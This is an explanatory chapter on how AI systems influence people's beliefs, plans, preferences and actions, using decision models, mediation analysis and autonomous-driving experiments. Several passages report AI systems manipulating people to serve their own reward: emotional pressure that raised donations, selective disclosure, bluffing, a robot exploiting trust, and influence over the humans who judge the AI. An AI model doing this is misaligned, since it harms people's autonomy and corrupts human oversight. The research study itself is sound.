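# How AI Systems Influence What People Do and Intend

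## Agents, plans and people who respond

When an AI system acts among people, some of its effects come from how people respond to what they see it do. Suppose a self-driving car has to change lanes in heavy traffic. It edges over the lane marking, the driver behind it in the next lane slows down, and a gap opens. The car doesn't control the other vehicle's brakes, so the gap depends on that driver noticing the car and deciding to slow down. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, uses this example to criticize the driving industry's common practice of treating human drivers as moving obstacles. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, had already turned it into a planning problem. Their planner also produced a plan to back up slightly at an intersection so that a human driver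 would go first.

Influence is any change in a person's beliefs, intentions, preferences or actions that an AI system's behaviour causes, whether or not the system aims at it. The term is neutral. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug, for example, wants their beliefs to change. But a system can also score well by changing people in ways they would object to. Telling these cases apart requires a fairly exact description of what the system did and what it changed in the person.

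### States, actions and policies

Researchers usually describe such cases with the mathematics of sequential decisions, in which an agent acts, the world changes, and the agent acts again. An agent is anything that chooses actions, human or artificial. The state, $s$, describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that knowing what happened earlier would not help predict what comes next. On the road, it includes the position, speed and heading of each car, along with the lane boundaries. An action, $a$, is what the agent does in that state, such as steering or braking. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that determines the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each possible action. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the next state will be $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

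The last ingredient is the reward, $R(s, a)$, a number that scores an action in a state. As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards from its starting state $s_0$:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that search for such a policy. Because the formula adds up rewards over time, the best policy may take a few actions that bring slightly less reward now but more later, including actions that change how a person will behave afterwards.

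The transition probability above has room for only one agent. Once a person is acting too, the next state depends on both:

$$P(s' \mid s, a_{AI}, a_H)$$

Here $a_{AI}$ is the AI's action and $a_H$ is the human's. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this form for a robot and a person who work together. At each step both observe the state and choose their actions, each sees what the other chose, and the next state is drawn according to the probabilities. Mathematicians call any such arrangement a game, even when the players are on the same side.

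This expression gives the consequences of two actions but doesn't describe how the person chose $a_H$, so it does not yet include any influence. Influence enters through the person's policy, and a good deal depends on what a modeller lets that policy respond to. In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), the person watches the robot act before choosing, so the human policy takes both the state and the robot's action as inputs, which one can write as $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, a_{AI})$. If the two act at the same time, the policy depends only on the state and becomes $\pi_H(a_H \mid s)$. The robot then cannot affect what the person does at this step, though it can still affect the next one by changing the state. A policy in this sense summarises what someone tends to do, and need not be a rule that the person follows or could state.

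The AI system does not have access to $\pi_H$ itself. What it may have is a human response model, an explicit or learned prediction of what the person will do given the situation and the AI's own behaviour. It is also possible to leave the person out as a separate party and average their responses into the world:

$$\bar{P}(s' \mid s, a_{AI}) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s, a_{AI})\, P(s' \mid s, a_{AI}, a_H)$$

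*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) does something close to this in training. For each episode it draws a partner at random from a pool of ready-made policies, and the partners' behaviour becomes part of how the environment works for the AI agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep the human as a separate actor, because a person modelled only as part of the environment has no reason to teach the robot anything. The averaged version has a different drawback for studying influence, which is that it mixes the effects of the car's own movement with those of the driver's braking. A system can then learn that edging forward opens gaps without representing that a person is opening them.

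Whether an AI's influence benefits a person also depends on whether the two share a reward. In *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) they do, so a change in the person's behaviour that raises the AI's reward also benefits the person, provided the reward fairly represents what the person cares about. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) gives each party its own objective. The robot knows both objectives, but the person does not know the robot's. In this set-up, influence that advances the robot's objective may not benefit the person.

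### Action, belief, intention and preference

Suppose the driver in the next lane brakes. A camera can record this action, but the reason for it is harder to see. The driver may have believed the car beside them was about to cut in. They may have been planning to take the next exit and would have slowed down anyway, or they may value a quiet drive over a quick one. The braking looks the same in each case, but the driver's later actions will differ. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, still count reasoning about such partly observable states as a foundational challenge for the field.

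A belief is what a person takes to be true, and modellers usually write it as a set of probabilities over the states the world might be in. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models an AI assisting a person whose reasoning has limits. In this model, the person's action depends on their belief and on what the AI has just done, and the next state of the environment depends only on the person's action. The AI's action affects how the person's cognitive state changes, so the assistant can affect the environment only through the person. This is a fair description of any system that only gives advice.

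A preference is what a person wants or values, and the person judges outcomes by it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent it as a number, $\theta$, that the person knows and the robot does not. In their example, the person and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Fifty of each is always worth 50, so the robot should make only paperclips if $\theta$ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and both if it is in between. The person can make only two items, and the robot learns about $\theta$ by watching which two they choose. In this model $\theta$ is fixed, so the robot can learn the preference but cannot change it. Describing an AI that changes what people want requires a model in which $\theta$ can change.

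### Intentions as settled plans

*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) argues that an intention is more than the strongest preference plus a belief about how to satisfy it. A person can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing there is no time for both, but it would be irrational to intend to do both. Intentions have to fit together because they are parts of plans, and people make plans in order to act on them.

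Bratman also points out that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that attract them equally. Whatever tips such a choice can change a person's plan without changing their beliefs about the options or their tastes. For example, a traveller who likes two routes equally and picks the coastal one will plan the rest of the day around it, without having learned anything new about either road or come to value the sea more.

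An example from Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) shows most clearly what a settled plan does. Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, and so has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. Together with Bratman's other plans, the intention also rules out some options. The afternoon limousine won't work because Bratman is meeting an old friend then. A cab or a bus after the meeting would work, and it makes sense to weigh speed against cost only for those two. Meanwhile, Bratman's spouse is making plans to meet the flight. When the time comes, the intention normally controls what Bratman does, and until then Bratman by default doesn't reconsider it.

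According to Bratman, people need this default because deliberation takes time and because they have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. So it can be reasonable to carry out a plan that one would have dropped after reconsidering it. Suppose someone on the way to the theatre learns that a string quartet is playing nearby. They might choose the quartet if they were deciding afresh, but the gain may not justify the effort of rethinking the evening, so they go to the play. Whether people reconsider a plan usually depends on habit and on what happens to catch their attention, rather than on a decision. An AI system that controls what catches a person's attention therefore has some influence over which plans the person reconsiders.

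Philosophers dispute parts of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes attempts to reduce intention to desire and belief, and theories that an intention is fundamentally a belief about what one will do. Some critics call the demand for consistency a myth. Most replies to Bratman, though, are about why a rational person should have to meet such demands. Someone predicting a driver's next twenty turns doesn't need to answer that question, as long as people do tend to make decisions early and stick to them.

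Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), expressed the account in logic, both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. Their central question is when an agent may drop a goal. A 1994 survey of agent theories, in its entry *Cohen and Levesque*, gives their definition of intention in two steps. An agent has a persistent goal that $p$ when it has the goal that $p$ eventually become true, believes that $p$ is not true now, and will not give up the goal until it believes either that $p$ has come about or that it never will. An agent intends to do an action when it has a persistent goal of having believed it was about to do the action and then having done it. The belief condition excludes accidents, so a person who meant to skip breakfast but missed it only because they forgot to eat has not carried out the intention in this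 sense. The theory also allows an agent to expect side effects without intending them, as a driver expects to use up fuel.

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) describe software agents that represent beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) separately. An agent with what they call fanatical commitment keeps a goal until it believes the goal has been achieved or is impossible. An agent with relativised commitment also drops the goal if it stops believing in the reason for it. By these definitions, a traveller who believes a travel assistant's report that a train is cancelled will drop the plan to take it, even if the report is false. Real people also abandon plans because they forget, get bored or give in to temptation, which the logic does not cover.

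Intentions deserve separate attention because much of what a person does later depends on them. The person's policy can be written as $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, a_{AI}, g)$, where $g$ is the plan they are following. If the merging car makes a driver brake once, $g$ stays the same. The driver loses two seconds and continues to the same exit, and their later actions differ only as far as those two seconds matter. If a navigation assistant gets the driver to take the coastal road instead, $g$ changes, and every later turn comes from a different policy until the driver arrives or gives up. The new plan also affects where the driver stops for fuel and what they tell the people waiting for them, who then adjust their own plans. Because people don't readily reconsider a settled plan, the effect can continue after the assistant has been switched off. Changing an intention usually has more lasting effects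 than changing a single action, but there are clear exceptions, since signing a contract can matter more than a year of changed plans, and an intention dropped after five minutes hardly matters.

### Training on human feedback

Many AI systems that talk with people are language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. In the same vocabulary, the conversation so far is the state, the reply is the action, and the model is the policy. No simple formula can score how good a reply is, so developers get the reward from people, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

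*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes three steps. Developers start with a model that can already predict text and train it to imitate replies that people have written. Then human annotators compare replies, and the developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives each reply a score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards replies that score well. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the annotator sees two answers to the same query $x$ and picks one, and the usual assumption about that choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

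$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that the annotator picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. There are variants. Direct preference optimisation trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and Lambert (2025), in a book also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covers further stages that developers now use, such as rejection sampling and on-policy distillation, around the same basic recipe.

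Engineers call these comparisons "preferences", which can be confusing because each one records an action, such as picking the left-hand answer. The reward model learns to predict which answer the annotator picks. That choice is evidence of what the annotator values, but it also depends on what they believe about the two answers and how carefully they read them.

### Four routes to a person's conduct

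Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021), in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*, divide an AI agent's actions into physical ones, which change the environment, and informative ones, which change what someone knows. Adding plans and values gives four ways an AI system can affect what a person does. It can change the situation so that someone with the same beliefs, plans and preferences does better to act differently, as when a delivery robot blocks one of two corridors. It can change beliefs by what it shows or leaves out. Mirsky and colleagues note that selective disclosure can alter a decision even when every disclosed fact is true. It can change intentions, as when it offers a traveller a complete itinerary before they have made their own. It can change preferences, as a recommender system would if showing a viewer one kind of video for months gave them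 a taste for it. One act may well do several of these at once. For example, a car that edges over the lane line leaves the driver behind it less room and also gives that driver reason to believe it is moving over.

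## How influencing a person differs from changing the world

One reasonable objection is that influence doesn't need a separate theory, because people are part of the world. A driver who brakes when another car edges over the line is responding to an event, as an automatic door does. The driver is less reliable, but a good planner has to predict both. Serafini and colleagues define an AI agent's environment to include the humans in it. On this view, an AI that gets someone to step aside has simply changed the state of the world, and the usual mathematics applies.

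### Folding the person into the environment

The algebra bears the objection out. The averaged transition probability $\bar{P}$ from the previous section depends only on the state and the AI's action, and the same averaging works for the reward:

$$\bar{R}(s, a_{AI}) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s, a_{AI})\, R(s, a_{AI}, a_H)$$

A robot that has both can plan as though it were alone. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) gives the planning rule, a version of Bellman's equation, which in this notation reads:

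$$V^*(s) = \max_{a_{AI}} \left[ \bar{R}(s, a_{AI}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar{P}(s' \mid s, a_{AI})\, V^*(s') \right]$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the robot can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The equation does not distinguish the person from the rest of the robot's environment. Replacing the person with a machine programmed to respond in the same way would leave $\bar{P}$, $\bar{R}$ and the best action unchanged.

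This works as long as $\pi_H$ is accurate and doesn't change. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* states that the robot faces a single-agent problem only if the human policy is stationary. People who learn violate that assumption, and a standard fix is to add whatever changes in the person to the state. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) does this for a person with an imperfect understanding of how a robot moves. It makes the person's understanding a state variable and includes a model of how they learn in the transition function. The best policy then changes that understanding whenever doing so brings more reward, even though nobody has told the robot to teach.

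Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, take the same approach in a chase game, where the hidden part of the state is the target the person has chosen. More recently, *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) also takes this approach, training robot policies in simulated environments that each contain a different model of human behaviour.

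So the objection is right about computation, because a planner with a correct model of the person loses nothing by treating them as machinery. But the correct model is harder to write down than the algebra suggests, and the sum over $a_H$ discards information one may want.

### What the folded model leaves out

People respond not only to an AI's last action but also to what they think it is trying to do and what it would do in other circumstances. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested a simulated car that planned with a fixed model of the human driver and earned reward for slowing the driver down without a collision. Forty-five people online and 10 at a steering wheel each encountered the car 36 times, on highways and at intersections and roundabouts. At first people tended to give way. By the last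 encounters, the online participants chose to pass the car significantly more often, and those at the wheel got significantly further along the road. The online participants' behaviour did not change significantly at the roundabout, perhaps because hardly anyone had yielded there at first. The drivers had practised beforehand until they scored like experts, so the changes probably came from learning what the car was trying to do rather than from better driving.

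A state variable that records past encounters could capture this, and Sagheb and colleagues propose something of the kind. There is a harder case. Suppose drivers hear that a certain make of self-driving car always lets queue-jumpers in. They start cutting in ahead of such cars, including one that has done nothing so far except keep its lane. Neither its last action nor its history differs from that of any other car. What differs is what it would do, so the transition probability has to include the policy itself:

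$$P(s' \mid s, a_{AI};\, \pi_{AI})$$

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies learning in environments like this. ("Newcomblike" refers to a puzzle in decision theory about a predictor who acts on a forecast of your choice.) As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises the result, agents that learn a value for each action can settle only on "ratifiable" policies and may miss the best one. A policy is ratifiable if each of its actions looks best once the world is already responding to that policy. The best policy for the car might be never to let queue-jumpers in, since few would then try. But once somebody is halfway in, letting them finish is better than blocking them. A method that scores actions one at a time will learn to let them in, and other drivers will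 learn that the car gives way.

People also supply the objective and judge how well the AI meets it. In the folded equation, $R$ is set from outside and doesn't change, but in much of AI it comes from human judgment, which the AI's actions can alter. Moving a chair doesn't change how anyone marks the robot's work, but persuading the person who marks it might. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, point out that the usual diagram of a safe AI has no arrows leading into human evaluation. If the AI can influence that evaluation, a rising score may mean that the outcome got better or that the judge changed. They also argue that systems built to satisfy human intent will converge on reducing people's control over their own lives. They support this stronger claim with conceptual argument and simulations in simple environments, so it remains a conjecture.

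People may not rate an AI lower even when they feel it has influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI agent changed how much participants gave by making its existing argument personally relevant to them. This seems to have worked by making them feel worse, so that they gave in order to feel better. These participants reported feeling more influenced, but their ratings of the agent's trustworthiness, competence and correctness stayed about the same.

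Another difference is that a person, unlike a chair, has a claim to choose where to stand. Serafini and colleagues treat humans as part of the environment, but partly separate them from it by requiring that people can always intervene and that the agent can detect when someone wants to interrupt it.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows formally what folding loses here. In the model, the AI can only send messages. With probability $\varepsilon$ the person does what the message directs, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. Oberman measures the AI's influence on the person's action and the next state together, and this influence equals $\varepsilon$ whenever the advised action differs from the person's default. A measure based only on how far the messages shift the probabilities of the next state can miss this influence. Oberman's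 smallest example has only one state, so that measure is zero even when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and every action the person takes comes from the AI. Similarly, somebody who lets an assistant choose all their meals may end each day just as well fed. The folded transition function can't show whether the AI changed the person's action, because it has already summed over the person's actions.

How an AI steers someone can matter even when the task is the same. Nakahashi and Yamada had 100 adults in Japan play their chase game, in which the person and the agent had to trap a target from both sides and it was hard to see which target they could catch. One version of the agent guided people explicitly to the best target. Another chose its movements so that people could work out for themselves which target it was heading for. This second version led people to better choices, and they still felt that they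 had kept the initiative. It is less clear whether they actually had. Mitelut and colleagues review evidence that the sense of being in control can differ from actual control, which could easily happen when people don't notice that they are being guided.

### Direct effects and effects through the person

To keep the person visible, one can split the result of an AI's action into the part that comes by way of the person's response and the part that doesn't. The tools come from mediation analysis, a branch of causal statistics, and the standard definitions are those of Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001. Let $X$ be the AI's action, $Z$ the person's response and $Y$ the outcome. Let $x^*$ be a reference action, such as waiting, and $x$ the action of interest. The total effect is the difference that the action makes when the person responds as they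 naturally would:

$$TE = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

The direct effect compares the same two actions but keeps the person's response as it would have been under the reference action, written $Z_{x^*}$:

$$NDE = E[Y_{x,\, Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

The $N$ stands for "natural" because the person's response keeps the pattern it would naturally have under $x^*$. The rest of the total effect, $E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x,\, Z_{x^*}}]$, goes through the person.

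Take a robot that meets someone in a narrow corridor and can wait or advance. If it waits, the person yields with probability 0.1, and if it advances, with probability 0.8. The chance that the robot gets past quickly depends on what both of them do:

| | Person yields | Person does not yield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot advances | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Robot waits | 0.5 | 0 |

A waiting robot passes quickly with probability $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.05$. An advancing robot does so with probability $0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.84$, so the total effect of advancing is 0.79. If the robot advanced but the person still yielded only one time in ten, as they do when it waits, the chance of passing quickly would be $0.1 \times 1.0 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$. The direct effect is therefore $0.28 - 0.05 = 0.23$. The remaining 0.56, about seven-tenths of the total, comes from the person yielding more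 often when the robot advances.

The figure of 0.56 measures how much the change in the person's response helps a robot that is advancing. Pearl's indirect effect instead holds the robot at the reference action, waiting, and measures how much it would gain if the person responded as though it were advancing. That robot would pass quickly with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$, a gain of only 0.35. The two measures differ by 0.21 because of an interaction. Yielding raises an advancing robot's chance of passing quickly by 0.8 but a waiting robot's by only 0.5, and advancing raises the probability of yielding by 0.7. In a linear system there would be no interaction, and the two measures would be equal.

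Both the direct and indirect effects are useful in practice. In Pearl's example, a firm is considering whether to conceal a decision from a competitor or bluff the competitor into believing it has made the decision. The firm needs to know the direct effect to evaluate concealment and the indirect effect to evaluate the bluff. The robot would be bluffing if it flashed a light as if about to advance and then stayed where it was.

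A good experiment alone cannot separate a robot's direct effect from its effect through the person's response, because nobody can observe how one person responds to both an advancing robot and a waiting robot in the same encounter. Averages over many people can separate the two under certain conditions. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) includes the condition that the action must not cause something else that affects both the response and the outcome. If the advancing robot also triggers an automatic door, and the open door gives the person somewhere to step and the robot more room, the data no longer separate the two effects. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) adds that a natural direct effect means little in practice until someone says how to bring it about. In the corridor, a screen that hides the robot might bring it about. For a chatbot, it is hard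 to say what it would mean to give advice without the person responding to it, though a system that only gives advice has no direct effect anyway.

The same split helps in working out whether an objective rewards the path through the person, and in designing objectives that exclude it.

### Measuring influence on another agent's actions

Mediation analysis needs an outcome to divide up. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure influence on behaviour alone. Agent $k$ acts, agent $j$ sees the action and responds, and the measure asks how far $j$'s probabilities differ from what they would be on average over everything $k$ might have done:

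$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\!\left[\, p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j) \,\middle\|\, p(a^j \mid s^j) \,\right]$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are the same. The second distribution is an average over $k$'s possible actions, weighted by how likely $k$ was to take each one. Over many encounters, the expected value of each term is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's.

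In the corridor, if the robot advances half the time, people yield 45% of the time on average. Advancing then scores 0.37 bits of influence and waiting scores 0.42, so waiting is the more influential act by this measure. If the robot advances 95% of the time, people yield 76.5% of the time on average, and advancing scores about 0.005 bits. A robot that always advances scores zero, although people yield to it far more than they would if it waited. The measure therefore reflects whether people's behaviour varies with the robot's choices, rather than how much the robot's presence or habits have changed that behaviour.

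Jaques and colleagues used the measure as a reward to get agents, which were programs, to cooperate in two games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. In *Cleanup*, agents collect apples but someone has to clean the river, and in *Harvest*, they share a limited stock of apples. Each influencing agent received a weighted sum of its ordinary reward and $c^k$. Groups with influence-rewarded agents earned significantly more total reward than groups of standard agents, and more than groups whose agents could see each other's actions but got no reward for influence. In one *Cleanup* run, the influencer learned to move only when pursuing an apple, so its movement signaled to another agent that there was an apple outside that agent's field of view, and its stillness signaled that there was none.

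In a second experiment, the agents could also send each other symbols. Across 100 training conditions, the more these messages influenced an agent, the more reward it tended to get, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. In a third experiment, each agent estimated its influence using a model it had learned of the others, so training no longer required access to their policies.

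These results come from work on getting programs to coordinate, and they transfer poorly to people. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that agents are rewarded for affecting others whether or not the effect benefits anyone. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways, but argue that messages avoid this problem because a listener trained only on its own reward will ignore messages that don't help it. They also note that this argument may depend on repeated encounters, in which listeners stop heeding an agent that lies. People are not trained on a single reward in this way, and the participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* changed what they gave after a message that first made them feel worse.

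### When one policy depends on another

The queue-jumpers respond to a policy before the car has done anything to them, and none of these measures deals with that. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a model that does. An ordinary causal diagram has a node for each event and arrows from causes to effects. The model adds a node for each agent's decision rule, with arrows into it from whatever the agent takes into account when choosing the rule, including the other agents' rules. These arrows can form a cycle when each agent's best rule depends on the other's. There may then be several solutions, or none, so the answer to a causal question can be a set of numbers.

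Their running example is an automated hiring system. A worker, equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to spend three years at university. The system's only information is whether the worker has a degree. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and studying lowers the worker's payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard-working one. In one equilibrium, meaning a pair of rules that are best replies to each other, the system hires people without degrees, nobody studies, and workers end up with 5. In another, it always hires graduates and hires others at most 60% of the time, so everybody studies and workers average 3.5. The system's rule therefore affects what a person does before the system assesses them. A single-agent model of the system includes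 only its own actions, offering or refusing a job, which come too late to explain why the worker enrolled. One could write the worker's response to a given hiring rule into the environment, but would have to rewrite the environment for every rule considered.

The model also distinguishes changes that agents know about when they choose their rules from changes that come afterwards. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament. If the hiring system can adjust, its best rule is to hire everyone, because a degree no longer indicates temperament. Hammond and colleagues calculate that workers then receive an average payoff of 4.25. If the lottery is instead kept secret, and begins from an equilibrium in which nobody studies and the system would reject any graduate, the average is 1.75 under the same payoffs. University attendance is the same in both cases,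 and the difference comes entirely from whether the hiring system could revise its rule. A standard causal model cannot represent that distinction, because its mechanisms do not respond to one another.

When policies get fixed matters for influence because going first can be an advantage. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses the same kind of model to represent an agent that gains by committing to a policy before the game begins. For example, a carmaker would gain by announcing that its car never lets queue-jumpers in, if drivers believed it.

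To get answers from a causal game, the modeller has to specify how each agent chooses its rule. Hammond and colleagues mostly assume that the agents all know the set-up and respond optimally to each other, though their framework also allows looser principles, such as choosing a rule that is good enough. People dealing with an AI system seldom know its policy, so they respond to a guess based on what they have heard, how the system looks and what it has just done.

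## Changing the situation a person responds to

A driver who wants to get home quickly and safely will slow down when another car edges into the lane ahead. The driver's aims haven't changed, but a lower speed now serves them best. A planner can influence the driver in this way without telling them anything or changing what they value. It needs a model of the driver's aims and a way to predict how the driver will respond when the situation changes.

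Take a driver who chooses a speed $u$ while a self-driving car intrudes a distance $m$ into the lane. The driver's reward is

$$R_H = -(u-30)^2 - \big(u-(30-10m)\big)^2$$

The first term is highest at the driver's preferred speed of 30. The second is highest at the speed that feels safe, which drops by 10 for each unit of intrusion. The driver does best halfway between the two, at $u^* = 30 - 5m$.

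The car's reward is $R_R = -(u-27)^2 - m^2$, which is highest when the driver's speed is 27 and the car doesn't intrude. If the planner assumes that the driver will stay at 30, intruding only lowers the reward, so it chooses $m = 0$. If it substitutes $30-5m$ for $u$, the reward becomes $-(3-5m)^2 - m^2$. This is highest at $m = 30/52$, or about 0.58, where the driver slows to about 27.1 and the car's reward rises from −9 to −0.35. If we split this gain as in the corridor example, the direct effect of intruding is −0.33 and the effect through the driver is 8.99.

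### Planning through the driver's response

In practice nobody hands the planner a formula for the driver's reward. Sadigh and colleagues had to learn it from people's driving, and Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, sets out the method in full. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features, $r_H = w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ measures such things as speed, distance from the edge of the road and closeness to other cars. People drive in a simulator, and the method searches for the weights $w$ that make their driving most probable, assuming that higher-scoring manoeuvres are exponentially more likely:

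$$P(u_H \mid x_0, w) = \frac{\exp\big(R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)\big)}{\int \exp\big(R_H(x_0, u_R, \tilde{u}_H)\big)\, d\tilde{u}_H}$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting state, $u_H$ and $u_R$ are the driver's and the car's steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and $R_H$ is the sum of $r_H$ over that time. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it works back from behaviour to a reward.

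With the weights fixed, the planner can predict the driver's best response to any plan the car might follow, and then choose the plan that scores best given that response:

$$u_H^*(x_0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)$$

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big)$$

In a full game, the driver would also try to influence the car. Sadigh leaves this out, partly because such games are very hard to compute and partly because people don't solve games in everyday tasks. The driver in the model takes the car's plan as given. This is plausible if the plan covers a short enough time for the driver to see where the car is heading.

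To improve a plan, the planner needs to know how a small change in it alters the car's reward, both directly and by way of the driver:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}$$

The awkward part is $\partial u_H^*/\partial u_R$, because $u_H^*$ is itself the result of an optimisation. But at the driver's best response the slope $\partial R_H/\partial u_H$ is zero, and it has to stay zero as the car's plan changes. Differentiating that condition gives

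$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\, \partial u_R}$$

In the speed example, the second derivative is −4 and the mixed derivative is −20, so the derivative of $u^*$ with respect to $m$ is −5, which matches the slope of $u^* = 30 - 5m$. The car carries out only the first step of its plan, then plans again from wherever the two vehicles have ended up.

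### The 2016 driving experiments

The car's basic reward was for avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed. When the researchers added a penalty on the square of the driver's speed, the car merged in front of the driver, who then had to brake. When they instead rewarded the car based on the driver's sideways position, it blocked two lanes, so the driver moved into the third. When they rewarded it for the driver going first at an intersection, it backed up slightly, as described earlier. Nobody had programmed these moves as signals. Anca Dragan, one of the researchers, told Nextgov that the model of human behaviour had carried over to the four-way stop, where backing up was right, though it would not have been on a highway (*These Robots Act Differently When You're Around*, 2016).

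The car also influenced drivers when its reward included nothing about them. A poster on the work by Sadigh and colleagues contrasts a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle, and so merges behind, with one that expects the driver to brake and merges ahead. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that accounting for the driver's response was more efficient than planning around the driver as a moving obstacle.

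Ten licensed drivers, each with at least two years' experience, then tried the three situations in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In each situation, they encountered a car using either the basic reward or one that included the intended effect on the driver. Squared speed was significantly lower when the reward included slowing people down ($F(1,160) = 228.54$, $p < 0.0001$). People also drove further left or right as the car's reward specified ($F(2,227) = 55.58$, $p < 0.0001$), and significantly more of them went first at the intersection ($\chi^2(1,129) = 106.41$, $p < 0.0001$). Their speeds changed in the planned direction but didn't closely match the model's prediction. The small p-values come from many drives by the same ten people, so they are weak evidence of how much drivers in general would respond. Still, a reward learned from a modest amount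 of simulated driving was enough to shift real people's driving in the intended direction.

### Actions that make a person reveal a goal

One set of weights cannot describe every driver. Some would never brake to let a car in, and others are looking at their phones. In a second 2016 project, which Sadigh's thesis also covers, the car keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each type of driver $\theta$, and updates it after every action it sees:

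$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, P(u_H \mid x_t, u_R, \theta)$$

Its reward then includes a bonus for becoming less uncertain:

$$\lambda\big(\mathrm{Ent}(b_t) - \mathrm{Ent}(b_{t+1})\big) + r_R$$

$\mathrm{Ent}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of information relative to the car's ordinary reward. Suppose the car assigns a 50% probability to a driver being attentive. If it stays in its lane, attentive and distracted drivers behave alike, so it learns nothing. If it nudges over, attentive drivers brake 90% of the time and distracted drivers 20% of the time. The nudge is then expected to reduce the car's uncertainty by about 0.4 bits, from an initial 1 bit. This information makes the nudge worthwhile even if the car does not need to merge yet.

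The planner generated actions that probed the driver: nudging into the next lane, braking slightly in front of the driver and inching into an intersection. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove the other car, paying attention in some runs and playing a phone game in others. The planner's car identified whether they were distracted significantly more accurately when it probed than when it only watched. It also backed off when the driver was distracted. In a simulation of a driver who might want to merge, the car slowed and moved aside to test the driver's response. This let the driver merge sooner, although the car's reward did not include a term for helping.

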